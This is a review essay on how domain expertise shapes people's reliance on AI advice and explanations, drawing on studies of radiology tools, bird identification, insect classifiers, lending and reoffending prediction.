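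| Usual response to a conflicting result | Investigated it, then accepted or overruled it | Glanced at it and dismissed it | Looked again at the same X-ray and kept the first estimate |

Published studies rated all three tools as about equal to radiologists. In each department, the radiologists formed their own diagnosis before looking at the tool's result, the order Xu and colleagues recommend for clinicians. That order did not guarantee careful checking, since the radiologists in only one department usually worked through conflicts between their own diagnosis and the tool's result.

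### When the tool disagreed

In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool's result conflicted with the radiologist's first judgment. The bone-age tool roughly agreed with the radiologists about a third of the time. The other two tools sometimes failed to mark a spot that worried the radiologist, but more often they marked spots the radiologist had considered normal or had not noticed.

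Radiologists who disagree with a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons, but with these tools they could only guess. One breast radiologist couldn't tell why the tool had marked some flecks of calcium but not others that looked identical. Two children's radiologists discussed whether the bone-age tool was basing its answer on the wrist bones, which one of them thought a poor guide, but they had no way to find out. These unexplained second opinions increased the radiologists' doubt instead of reducing it.

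The radiologists also had little time to resolve the disagreements. Those in breast imaging read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. An extra half-minute per patient would add about 50 minutes to the day. Radiologists normally consult a colleague only when they are unsure, but the tools gave an assessment of every case.

### Investigating a marked nodule

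Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the ways experts relate a tool's claim to their own. In the chest department, this usually worked as follows:

1. The radiologist searched the scan alone, first in five-millimetre slices and then in one-millimetre slices, and decided which spots were nodules.
2. The radiologist clicked to display the tool's circles. If they matched the first judgment, the radiologist moved on to the report.
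3. If there was an unexpected circle, the radiologist zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule ends abruptly.
4. The radiologist changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and looked for it on earlier scans. A spot that has not grown in five years is probably harmless.
5. The radiologist accepted the mark, overruled it, or formed a new judgment that drew on both views.

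In one case, the tool marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not reported. He examined each, overruled one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist quickly recognised two unexpected marks as normal pieces of bone. The department came to depend on the tool. When it stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, and reluctantly finished her report without it.

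The radiologists "interrogated" the tool by collecting their own evidence about the marked spot. This helped them decide whether it was a nodule, but did not show them why the tool had marked it. Experts are supposed to use explanations to do this kind of checking, but these radiologists did it without any.

The radiologists checked thoroughly only when the tool disagreed with them. One senior radiologist was comfortable reporting no nodules when neither the radiologist nor the tool had found any. That is reasonable, because two negative readings are better evidence than one. But if both had missed the same nodule, nothing prompted the radiologist to look again. The tool was therefore most useful for catching nodules that the radiologist had missed.

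### Dismissed marks and unexplained ages

The breast radiologists also opened the tool's results but rarely investigated them. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark and, if they had already judged the spot normal, dismissed it as a false alarm. One had seen the marked lump on images from a couple of years earlier and saw no reason to reconsider it. They also ignored the tool when it didn't mark a spot that worried them, because they would not cancel a biopsy for that reason.

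After years of seeing the tool mark spots that turned out not to matter, the breast radiologists thought it added a step to their work and little else. With three minutes to spend, they may have been sensible to ignore it, though doing so sometimes caused problems. One radiologist had called a woman back for more images because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Following the tool might have spared the woman the extra visit. But if the radiologists had always followed it, they would have sent home any woman whose cancer it had missed.

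Radiologists in the children's department were enthusiastic about the tool at first, because matching an X-ray to a standard image seemed an ideal job for a computer. The standard images are a year apart, so the radiologists reported bone ages in whole years, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. They didn't know how anyone could justify such a precise figure. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, and the tool's estimate was close to ten. She looked at the X-ray and the standard images again to find out why, learned nothing new and kept her estimate.

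Lebovitz and colleagues say that the breast and children's radiologists mostly either ignored the tool or accepted its results without reflection. Nearly all the cases in the paper are examples of ignoring it, so they support the claim that these radiologists did not work through the results, but provide little evidence that the radiologists deferred to the tool.

### Why only one department checked

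The researchers found no important differences between the departments in attitude to AI. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways, so experience does not seem to explain who checked. However, all the participants were experts, so the study cannot show what a novice would do with an unexplained mark.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The chest radiologists were most afraid of overlooking a nodule, and a circle helps with that. Their scans also let them inspect the marked spot from several angles. The breast radiologists agonized more over whether a spot was cancer than over finding it, and a mark did little to settle that. The children's radiologists had only a number, with no marked spot to inspect. These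 reasons are plausible, but the three departments also differed in their tools, tasks, images and workloads, so the study cannot show how much each reason mattered.

The study also cannot show whether better displays would have changed what the radiologists did, because all three tools were about equally opaque. The bone-age tool's algorithm could map the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its answer, but Urbanside had not installed this feature. The map could have settled the argument about the wrist bones, though it would not have justified the extra eight months. Lebovitz and colleagues want more tools to offer explanations. They expect these to make experts more able, but not necessarily more willing, to engage with the results. Explanations take time to read, and the breast radiologists already thought the marks were not worth their time.

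Doctors' opinions about explanations are only a rough guide to whether they would use them. In *AI in medical diagnosis*, Gondocs and Dorfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about what they expected from diagnostic AI, and explainability was one of the four main themes. But doctors who want explanations in an interview may not read them during a busy clinic. More recent hospital data do not settle the question either, because the blood-clot tool in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study also gave no reasons, and the rate at which radiologists agreed with it does not show whether they looked at the scan again before agreeing.

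Watching people work can show whether they use a tool. A count of how often Urbanside's radiologists opened the results would have made the three departments look the same, although only one was really using its tool. Observers can also see the effects of a heavy workload and years of false alarms, which are hard to reproduce in a half-hour experiment. But they usually cannot tell who was right, because the correct diagnosis is often unknown at the time. Lebovitz and colleagues do not claim that the chest radiologists' checking made their diagnoses more accurate. To measure that, researchers need cases with known answers and must assign correct and incorrect advice at random.

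### Thinking aloud about wrong advice

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, ran an experiment of this kind and also asked the doctors to think aloud. The participants were 68 novices, mostly advanced medical students and first-year doctors, and 12 radiologists who averaged about nine years' experience. They decided whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease, using a CT image, a table of lung measurements and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The image and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, but the recommendation was right for one patient and wrong for another.

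In the main group of 47 novices, 77% diagnosed correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. Of the 44 who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer. So at least 12 people, a third of those who started out correct, gave up their diagnosis even though the evidence for it was on the screen.

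Switching was reasonable because they had been told that the AI was 90% accurate. Suppose a novice is right 77% of the time, and the novice and the AI make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the novice's chance of being right is 0.77 × 0.10 divided by (0.77 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.90), or about 27%. A novice who considers only the two accuracy rates should therefore side with the AI. To do better, the novice has to go back to the patient's data.

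Jussupow and colleagues use two kinds of monitoring to explain the differences between participants. In self-monitoring, doctors judge their own reasoning, and in system-monitoring, they judge how far to trust the system. Some participants did both without returning to the evidence. One novice correctly diagnosed COPD, then reflected that she was no expert, decided to trust the tool and changed her answer. Others returned to the evidence but examined only one side. Some of them rechecked the data behind their first diagnosis without considering why the AI might disagree, while the rest looked only for a way to make sense of the AI's answer. For example, one participant saw signs of COPD, read the AI's incorrect advice and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both.

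Some participants rejected wrong advice for bad reasons. One decided that an odd lung measurement had misled the AI, although the measurements were fine. The same reasoning would have led her to reject correct advice. Participants who explained away the AI's answer like this were about as confident, on average, as those who carefully weighed both sides (3.34 against 3.30 on the study's scale). Those who trusted the AI over themselves averaged 1.81. A doctor's confidence in overruling an AI is therefore poor evidence that the doctor has checked its advice.

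Participants in the group that weighed both sides acted much like Urbanside's chest radiologists. One of those radiologists deliberately set the AI's answer aside while forming her diagnosis, noticed that the two conflicted, and reviewed the whole scan again before rejecting the AI's advice.

The experienced radiologists re-examined the data more often than the novices when the advice was wrong, but they also ignored correct advice more often. Some reached a compromise diagnosis to fit the AI's answer. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices' with either correct or wrong advice, although with only 12 radiologists the study could have missed a large difference. Participants also ignored the AI much more often when they saw its advice after the other data. This order protects a doctor's first judgment, whether right or wrong, which may be partly why Urbanside's breast radiologists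 dismissed the tool so easily.

### Judging a tool by its labels

Experts can also check a tool as a whole before relying on it for individual patients. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months following 23 radiologists who helped decide which AI tools to adopt at Urbanside, a hospital. The radiologists assessed five tools, including one for bone age and a mammogram tool from a research group linked to the hospital.

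The radiologists began with each tool's published accuracy, usually its AUC, which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then asked who had supplied the "ground truth", the answers treated as correct when training and testing the tool. According to *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), the term normally means information known to be true from objective evidence, but in AI it means the labels in the data, which are often doctors' opinions.

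At first, the radiologists judged the labels by the labellers' qualifications. Then all five tools did worse than expected in the hospital's own trials. One was supposed to outline brain tumours but included part of the patient's scalp. The radiologists started asking how the labellers had worked. They found that the doctors who read images for the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms, though in practice a radiologist would always compare them with the new ones. Lebovitz and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the labels, but according to their own summary of the tool, the labels came from biopsies. In that case, the flaw was in the comparison between the tool and the doctors, which made the doctors look worse than they are.

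Next, the radiologists had to question their own answers, because the trials had used their colleagues' diagnoses as the standard. Experts often disagree about bone age and the edges of a tumour, and there may be no later test to show who was right. Suppose that experts' labels are wrong in 10% of cases with two possible answers, and that a tool matches the labels 95% of the time. The tool's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it differs from the labels only when they are right, to 95%, if it differs only when they are wrong. The same uncertainty affects experiments that treat specialists' judgment as the right answer, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

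The radiologists chose to pursue three of the five tools. They were willing to use the bone-age and brain-tumour tools because their existing methods were so unreliable. The third tool moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. They could tolerate its false alarms because a radiologist would still read every image. They were less sure about the two breast cancer tools because they could not tell if the benefits would justify the extra errors and time.

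## Bird and insect identification with faulty explanations

The tools at Urbanside gave no explanations, so the radiologists never saw a faulty one. An AI that explains its answers can identify a bird correctly but give an explanation that doesn't apply to that species. Someone who knows birds may notice the mistake and reject the correct answer because of it, while a beginner may not notice it. The checking hypothesis depends on a faulty explanation being a sign of a wrong answer, so it matters how people respond when a right answer comes with a faulty explanation.

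Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with 136 people in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI). They recruited participants through birding and conservation groups, including mailing lists of the Audubon Society in the US, and through a paid research panel filtered for people whose jobs involved nature, science or animals.

Each participant first took a test with six photographs. Three showed birds that most beginners would know, such as a Herring Gull. The other three showed much harder birds, such as a female Hooded Warbler, which looks very different from the male. A clustering algorithm then split the participants into two groups by how many families and species they had named correctly. The 83 "experts" averaged 84% on the test, and the 53 "non-experts" averaged 39%.

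### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong reasons

Participants then identified 12 more birds. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again, without ever learning whether they were right. About half saw a short written description, such as "a yellow belly" with black stripes on the breast. The others saw the three photographs that the AI's model rated most similar to the bird, without species names.

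Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong species. Each participant saw three birds in each of these four pairings:

| | Explanation fits the AI's answer | Explanation doesn't fit the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Identifies a Magnolia Warbler and shows three Magnolia Warblers | Identifies a Nashville Warbler but shows a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart |
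| **AI wrong** | Names the wrong species and shows three birds of that species | Calls a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler but shows three Tennessee Warblers |

The written descriptions could be wrong in a similar way. One gave the Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which it does not have.

The four pairings were equally common, so an explanation that didn't fit was as likely to come with a right answer as a wrong one. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the experiment does not show how often each pairing would occur in real use. Even if wrong answers were more likely than right ones to have poor explanations, rejecting every answer with a poor explanation could be a mistake. For example, if an AI is right 86% of the time, and its explanation fails to fit 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, about 55% of the answers with poor explanations would still be right.

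### How each group responded

Photographs that fitted the AI's answer made both groups more likely to adopt it when it was right, though the evidence of this was weaker for the experts. When the answer was wrong, the photographs had a significant effect only on the experts.

| Effect of photographs that fit, in percentage points | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: people who began with a wrong answer and switched to the AI's | +16 (p = 0.10) | +26 (p = 0.01) |
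| AI wrong: people who began with the right answer and kept it | −28 (p < 0.001) | No significant change |

The top row partly contradicts the idea that experts are the ones who reject correct answers because the explanations are faulty. Both groups did this, and non-experts did it more. People need no training to see that a yellow warbler does not look like a brightly coloured bunting. When the photographs fitted, non-experts hardly questioned the AI. They identified 49.3% of those birds correctly, close to the 50% they would have got by copying every answer.

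When the AI misidentified a bird, the photographs did the most harm to experts. Experts who started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three did. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the photographs persuaded the experts.

The 57% may not mean that the experts spotted a faulty explanation. As with the Tennessee Warbler, some of the photographs that did not fit the AI's answer showed the true species, so an expert could have kept the right answer because the pictures confirmed it.

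The result suggests that similar photographs chosen to match the AI's answer, as in the skin study by Xu and colleagues, can mislead people with some expertise too.

Written descriptions had much less effect. Whether the description fitted made no significant difference to how often non-experts adopted right answers (3 points, p = 0.68) or how often experts kept their own right answers (9 points, p = 0.41). The descriptions were short, and many would have suited several species, so even a knowledgeable reader had little to object to. A participant interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of explanations for bird identification, objected, "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." An expert can make such a specific objection only if the explanation shows which features the AI used.

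The experiment provides little evidence about how non-experts respond to wrong advice. Without help, they identified only 46 of 636 birds correctly, and the AI gave wrong advice on half of the birds. They probably received wrong advice on no more than about two dozen birds they had identified correctly, so "no significant change" in the table means very little. Experts kept their correct answers significantly more often than non-experts, but the rate for non-experts is very uncertain.

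Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, analysed the same 136 people, so their paper is not an independent replication of the first. They also found that a fitting explanation increased the adoption of right answers more among non-experts than among experts. In one passage about a graph they write the opposite, that non-experts adopted right answers more often when the explanation was incorrect, but this conflicts with the paper's regression and its separate analysis of the photographs.

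### Confident and tentative wording

Morrison and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Assertive ones used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", tentative ones used "might be" or "appears to be", and neutral ones used neither. The photographs came with a sentence in one of these three styles. Each participant saw every style once in each of the four pairings.

The wording had no detectable effect on how often people adopted right answers (p = 0.77 with descriptions and 0.79 with photographs) or kept their own right answers (p = 0.58 and 0.86). The researchers did not report separate tests of wording for experts and non-experts, and they compared accuracy by the type and fit of the explanation, not by its tone, so they could have missed a small effect in one group. The result differs from that of Calisto and colleagues' study of radiologists, which Morrison and colleagues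 cite as showing that the best tone depends on the reader's expertise.

Asked when they would prefer each style, 31 participants said the wording should reflect how confident the AI was. In the experiment it did not, because the researchers assigned the tone regardless of whether the answer was right. A participant who noticed the AI using "definitely" for a misidentified bird had good reason to ignore the wording from then on.

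### Team accuracy

| Birds identified correctly | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, written descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, written descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The AI identified exactly half of the birds correctly. Experts did better with its help than either they or the AI did alone. Non-experts improved far more but remained less accurate than the AI. Explanations that did not fit lowered non-experts' accuracy. They identified 36.7% of birds correctly when the photographs did not fit and 42.9% when the descriptions did not fit, compared with about 49% when either kind fitted.

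The experts' lead over the AI depends on the researchers' choice to make the AI wrong half the time. The photographs came from a set of 1,864 on which the AI was right 86% of the time. If the experts had behaved the same way with an AI that accurate, they would have needed to answer correctly on at least 97% of the birds it got right to match it. That seems unlikely, because some experts rejected the AI's right answers when the photographs looked wrong.

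Faulty explanations may also make people less accurate after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy both while they had the AI and when they later did the task alone. Birdwatchers could be affected in the same way, since some people interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* valued explanations as a way to learn to identify birds. A beginner who learns from a faulty explanation that Cerulean Warblers have grey heads may misidentify the species later.

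### Errors at the start or at the end

The order of an AI's mistakes can also affect the opinion people form of it over many answers. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with an insect image classifier that explained its answers. Its overall accuracy was the same for all participants, but some saw its errors near the beginning and others near the end.

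Among people who knew about insects, the classifier's early errors lowered their trust for the rest of the session. Those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust to match the classifier's performance as the session went on. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they did not know enough to recognise its errors.

If the classifier's accuracy is constant, the order of its errors should not affect how much people trust it at the end. Suppose it gets 12 insects out of 20 right, and all eight errors fall in either the first ten or the last ten. Its observed accuracy after ten insects is 20% if the errors come early and 100% if they come late, but after 20 it is 60% either way. Someone who thought the classifier might be changing should trust it more if the errors came early, because its recent record would be better. The experts whose trust stayed low after early errors were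 therefore giving those errors too much weight.

Expertise has a drawback here, because an expert can notice an early mistake and hold it against the system. Novices who can't recognise mistakes avoid this problem, but only because an AI that starts badly looks the same to them as one that starts well.

This finding supports Gaube and colleagues' decision to leave wrong diagnoses out of their second X-ray experiment. It also suggests that the ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment may have made the readers more trusting. However, lower trust does not always mean less reliance, and it did not among the radiologists in Gaube's first experiment.

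Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) found a related effect with a tool that recognises activities in cooking videos. People who saw its strengths first followed it too readily and made more mistakes, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do. Whether overreliance or underestimation matters more depends on how often the system is right.

### From birdwatchers to professionals

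Morrison and colleagues chose birds partly because people with different levels of skill are easier to find in birding than in radiology. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which asked bird experts to rank explanations, gives a similar reason. A bird photograph from a labelled collection also has a known species, whereas the "right answer" for a chest X-ray or a child's bone age is often the opinion of other doctors. Researchers can therefore be much more confident when they count how often people abandoned a correct answer.

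The meaning of "expert" is less certain. Morrison's experts scored 84% on the six-bird test but identified fewer than half of the next 12 birds without help. Only 45 of the 136 participants worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment, so many of the experts were probably keen amateurs. By contrast, the three specialists who helped prepare the materials for *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* each had more than 20 years' experience in birding or related work. People who join a birding study in their spare time may also be more curious about the AI than professionals whose employer has installed it.

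Studies can avoid self-selection by varying the task instead of the people. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 people about an AI that classified handwritten digits, written either in familiar numerals or in those of Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity greatly changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations, for both right and wrong classifications. Almost any adult is an expert at reading the familiar numerals, but this is a much simpler skill than diagnosing a disease.

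Birders in the experiment also did not know the place, habitat or time of year, as they would in the field. This information can rule out a species that looks right in a photograph, so they might make fewer errors outdoors. Similarly, doctors who saw only a photograph of a rash might have done better with the patient in front of them.

The stakes were also low. Participants earned about $5 for 24 minutes' work, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues warn that explanations that help in such settings may not help in healthcare or conservation. It is hard to predict how the effects would differ. A doctor has more reason to check the evidence than a birder in an online study, but Urbanside's breast radiologists had less than three minutes per patient.

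The team behind Wild Me, a tool for identifying animals in photographs, told Morrison and colleagues that some conservation organisations have junior biologists match animals with the AI's help and then ask a senior colleague to review the result. The experiment had no such review. Senior biologists could catch errors that their juniors missed, but if they see the AI's matching photographs before they look at the animal themselves, they may be persuaded in the same way as the expert birders.

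## Lending and crime prediction by users with and without domain knowledge

AI systems for lending and crime prediction use a table of facts about a person, such as income or previous arrests. They usually explain an estimate by listing weights that show how much each fact raised or lowered it. Judging whether a weight makes sense requires some knowledge of borrowers or offenders, so these explanations are seldom as easy to check as a bird photograph, where even a beginner can spot a mismatch.

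Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reader check whether the answer is correct. The reader must know enough about the task to recognise a correct answer, and checking must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. They compare checking an answer to checking a network whose points have been coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

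The evidence for this argument is 29 results from earlier experiments, each checked for whether people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation made it possible to verify the AI's answer. In the other 24 cases, the explanation did not make this possible, and 21 of them showed no gain. In the other three, people who saw explanations did better than both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Six of the 21 cases without a gain involved loans, fraud or predictions about defendants.

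The split looks almost too clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so they could have called a task verifiable because explanations worked on it. Their standard is also strict, since an explanation that raised a novice's performance almost to the AI's level would still count as a failure.

### Checking a loan decision

Suppose an electrician applies for a loan of $20,000 to buy a van. The lender rejects anyone whose chance of default is above 20%. The AI puts hers at 33%, recommends rejection and gives these weights:

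| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting point (10% of all applicants default) | −2.2 |
| Debt payments take 45% of her income | +1.2 |
| Five lenders checked her credit record last month | +0.9 |
| No missed payments in nine years | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **−0.7** |

The weights are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a total of −0.7 means odds of about 0.5, or a 33% chance of default.

A lay reader would probably accept this, because five credit checks in a month could easily mean that the electrician is running out of money. A loan officer would know that people buying a vehicle often ask several lenders for a quote, and would look at the credit record to see who made the checks. If they were all vehicle lenders in the same ten days, the electrician was comparing prices for one loan. If the model adds only 0.1 for a single check, counting the five checks as one replaces 0.9 with 0.1.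 The total falls to −1.5, or an 18% chance of default, and she qualifies.

The officer had to know about lending to question the weight and know where to look, but the check took far less time than going through the electrician's accounts. The arithmetic is this simple only if the model just adds up its weights. In many models the factors interact, so the officer would have to correct the entry and run the model again.

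The list of weights would not have helped the officer notice a missing factor. If the electrician's main customer was about to close, every weight could be reasonable and the estimate would still be too low. The officer would have to think to ask about her customers, just as a radiologist has to search for a tumour that the AI has not marked.

Even an accurate estimate of default risk does not establish whether a particular borrower will repay. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail and receive the same advice, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on their own judgment or the AI's according to which was more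 likely to be right, given what was known at the time. If 18% of similar applicants default, a lender who approves them all will make a bad loan 18% of the time, and knowledge of lending will not help unless it adds facts missing from the record. Experiments that score lending or reoffending decisions by the outcome therefore count some bad luck as overreliance.

Domain knowledge also matters after a user has spotted an AI's mistake, because the user still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, classifying images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 82% with the AI, while Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%. In a yes-or-no loan decision, an officer who knows the AI is wrong also knows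 the right answer, but an officer who also has to set the amount and the interest rate must still work those out.

### When checking is worth the effort

The maze experiments that Stanford HAI describes come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The paper treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against how much they value a correct answer. This would explain why the highlighted paths helped in the hardest mazes but not in the easy ones.

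In another experiment with 114 people, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Another version of the display turned the path blue from the point where the AI had gone through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they require no special knowledge, so their results do not show how expertise changes the choice. Their framework does suggest an answer. If checking never leads a person to reject right advice, its average value for each decision is:

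share of advice that is wrong × share of those errors the person would catch × cost of a mistake

Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of loans and each mistake costs $2,000. An officer who would catch half of the errors gains $200 per application on average by checking, while a lay person who would catch one in twenty gains $20. If a check takes $30 worth of work, it is worthwhile for the officer, but the lay person does better to accept the AI's advice. Gomez and colleagues (2023) warn that lay people may be unable to identify when an AI's recommendation is right or wrong. If so, following the AI is not necessarily laziness.

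Explanations may most help people who know enough to check a reason but would still find the whole task slow. For loan officers, this is probably the case more often with unusual applications than with routine ones.

### What people compared the weights with

Half of the 26 people in Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study used facts such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, a task a little like reading a loan file.

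One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Another didn't know the occupation, spent a long time studying the weights, found nothing unbelievable and followed the AI. Some objected to particular weights, for example because they thought age should count for more than education. Others, mostly people with machine learning experience, discounted predictions that put a high weight on gender because they knew that models can pick up biases from data, which someone who knows a lot about incomes may not think of.

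Participants first judged every case without help, so the researchers could count how often participants abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Feature weights | Two similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 |
| Profession, from a short biography | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |

In five of the eight cases where people abandoned a correct answer about income after seeing the weights, they admitted that they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation but had looked at only some of the weights. Of the ten people who abandoned a correct answer about profession, four disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. Evidently, people who notice a fault may still follow the AI if they don't trust their own objection.

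Many of the abandoned answers were probably guesses. Working alone, participants got 61% of the incomes right on a question with two options. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it 22% of the time, and nearly two thirds of their right answers were luck. A person who drops a lucky guess isn't ignoring their own knowledge. Similar cases with their true answers can help people who are guessing, because they add facts about the task that a list of weights lacks. When a participant and the AI had both been wrong about an income, the participant reached the right answer in 6 of 21 cases with examples and in 1 of 25 with weights.

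### Giving lay investors a lender's knowledge

If domain knowledge makes an explanation useful, supplying it should change how people respond to the AI. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) tested this with people who were not finance experts. An AI assistant advised participants as they invested money in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend directly to other individuals. Some participants also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant.

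Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), appears to include the same experiment and gives more detail about its design. Depending on their group, the 60 participants saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, saw it as part of the AI assistant, or did not see it.

| Effect of access to domain knowledge | Article | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
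| Reliance on the AI when it was wrong | Lower | Lower |
| Trust and other perceptions of the AI | Less trust | Limited effect |
| Performance | No effect on overall investing performance | Better task performance |

The article and the thesis agree that participants with domain knowledge were less likely to follow wrong advice, as the checking hypothesis predicts, but they conflict on whether this made participants better investors. They may be using different measures, since the article refers to overall investing performance and the thesis to task performance. Participants with domain knowledge may also have rejected more good advice, or avoided one bad loan only to put the money into another.

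Giving people domain knowledge comes closer to testing cause and effect than comparing professionals with lay people. Loan officers, for example, differ from the public in much more than what they know about loans. They may be better with numbers, more used to defending their decisions and more wary of computer systems, and any of these could explain why they overrule an AI. In the lending simulation, the researchers determined who had the knowledge, so these differences should matter much less.

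However, the experiment may understate the effect of years of practice, because a loan officer recognises a suspicious weight at once, while a lay investor has to read the displayed facts and work out which apply. It could also overstate the effect of knowledge, because any extra material might slow people down and make them think about the advice. Giving another group equally long but irrelevant information would help test this. The size of any effect is also uncertain, since each group had only about 20 people, if the groups were equal.

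Other lending experiments were not designed to compare people with and without domain knowledge. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, in *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, used an investment game in which an investor can keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower, who decides whether to repay. The investor receives 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise, so lending is profitable on average if the chance of repayment is above 50%. They kept the game abstract partly to limit the influence of what participants already knew. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a loan officer who took part could use little of their professional knowledge. In an online loan-approval experiment with 288 participants, Cau and colleagues (2025) compared people by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, not by what they knew about lending.

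Bauer and colleagues (2023) were mainly interested in how explanations affect the way people weigh information and what they believe about the world, which they note earlier research had not considered. These effects matter because verification works only if the reader's knowledge is independent of the AI. After seeing hundreds of explanations that put a high weight on credit checks, a loan officer might come to believe that credit checks are always a bad sign. The electrician's rejection would then look right to the officer as well.

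### Reoffending and forest cover

Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) varied the task rather than the information. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

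Each person judged 32 cases. For each case, they answered on their own, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other groups saw one of four kinds. Some saw similar past cases, and some saw counterfactuals, such as "fewer previous arrests would have reversed the prediction". Others saw feature importance, which usually ranks the factors by how much the model depends on them in general, or feature contribution, which usually gives weights for the particular case, as in the electrician's table.

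Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. They report that many of the explanations achieved none of these aims on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contribution achieved more of the aims than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's accuracy, although they are supposed to resemble the way people explain things to each other.

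The difference between the tasks fits the idea that explanations help people who can check them. Most people have some opinion about whether a long criminal record makes another offence more likely, so they can react to the weight a model gives to previous arrests. People who do not know where spruces grow cannot do the same with a weight on the slope of the ground. Counterfactuals show where the model changes its answer. They may have failed because readers can check this only if they know where the answer should change, and few people know how many arrests should turn a "no" into a "yes".

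Wang and Yin found that showing similar cases as examples was worse than feature-based explanations at producing appropriate reliance. Chen and colleagues note this finding, which conflicts with their own results. Researchers have chosen examples in different ways and tested them on different tasks, so there may be no general answer to which format is better.

Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. The pilot participants said that they knew more about reoffending, but nobody tested whether they did. Beliefs about who commits crimes include stereotypes, and a person who compares the model's weights with a false belief will object to good advice and approve of bad advice. The two tasks also differ in that the trees already exist at the time of the prediction, whereas reoffending depends on what happens to the defendant over the next two years.

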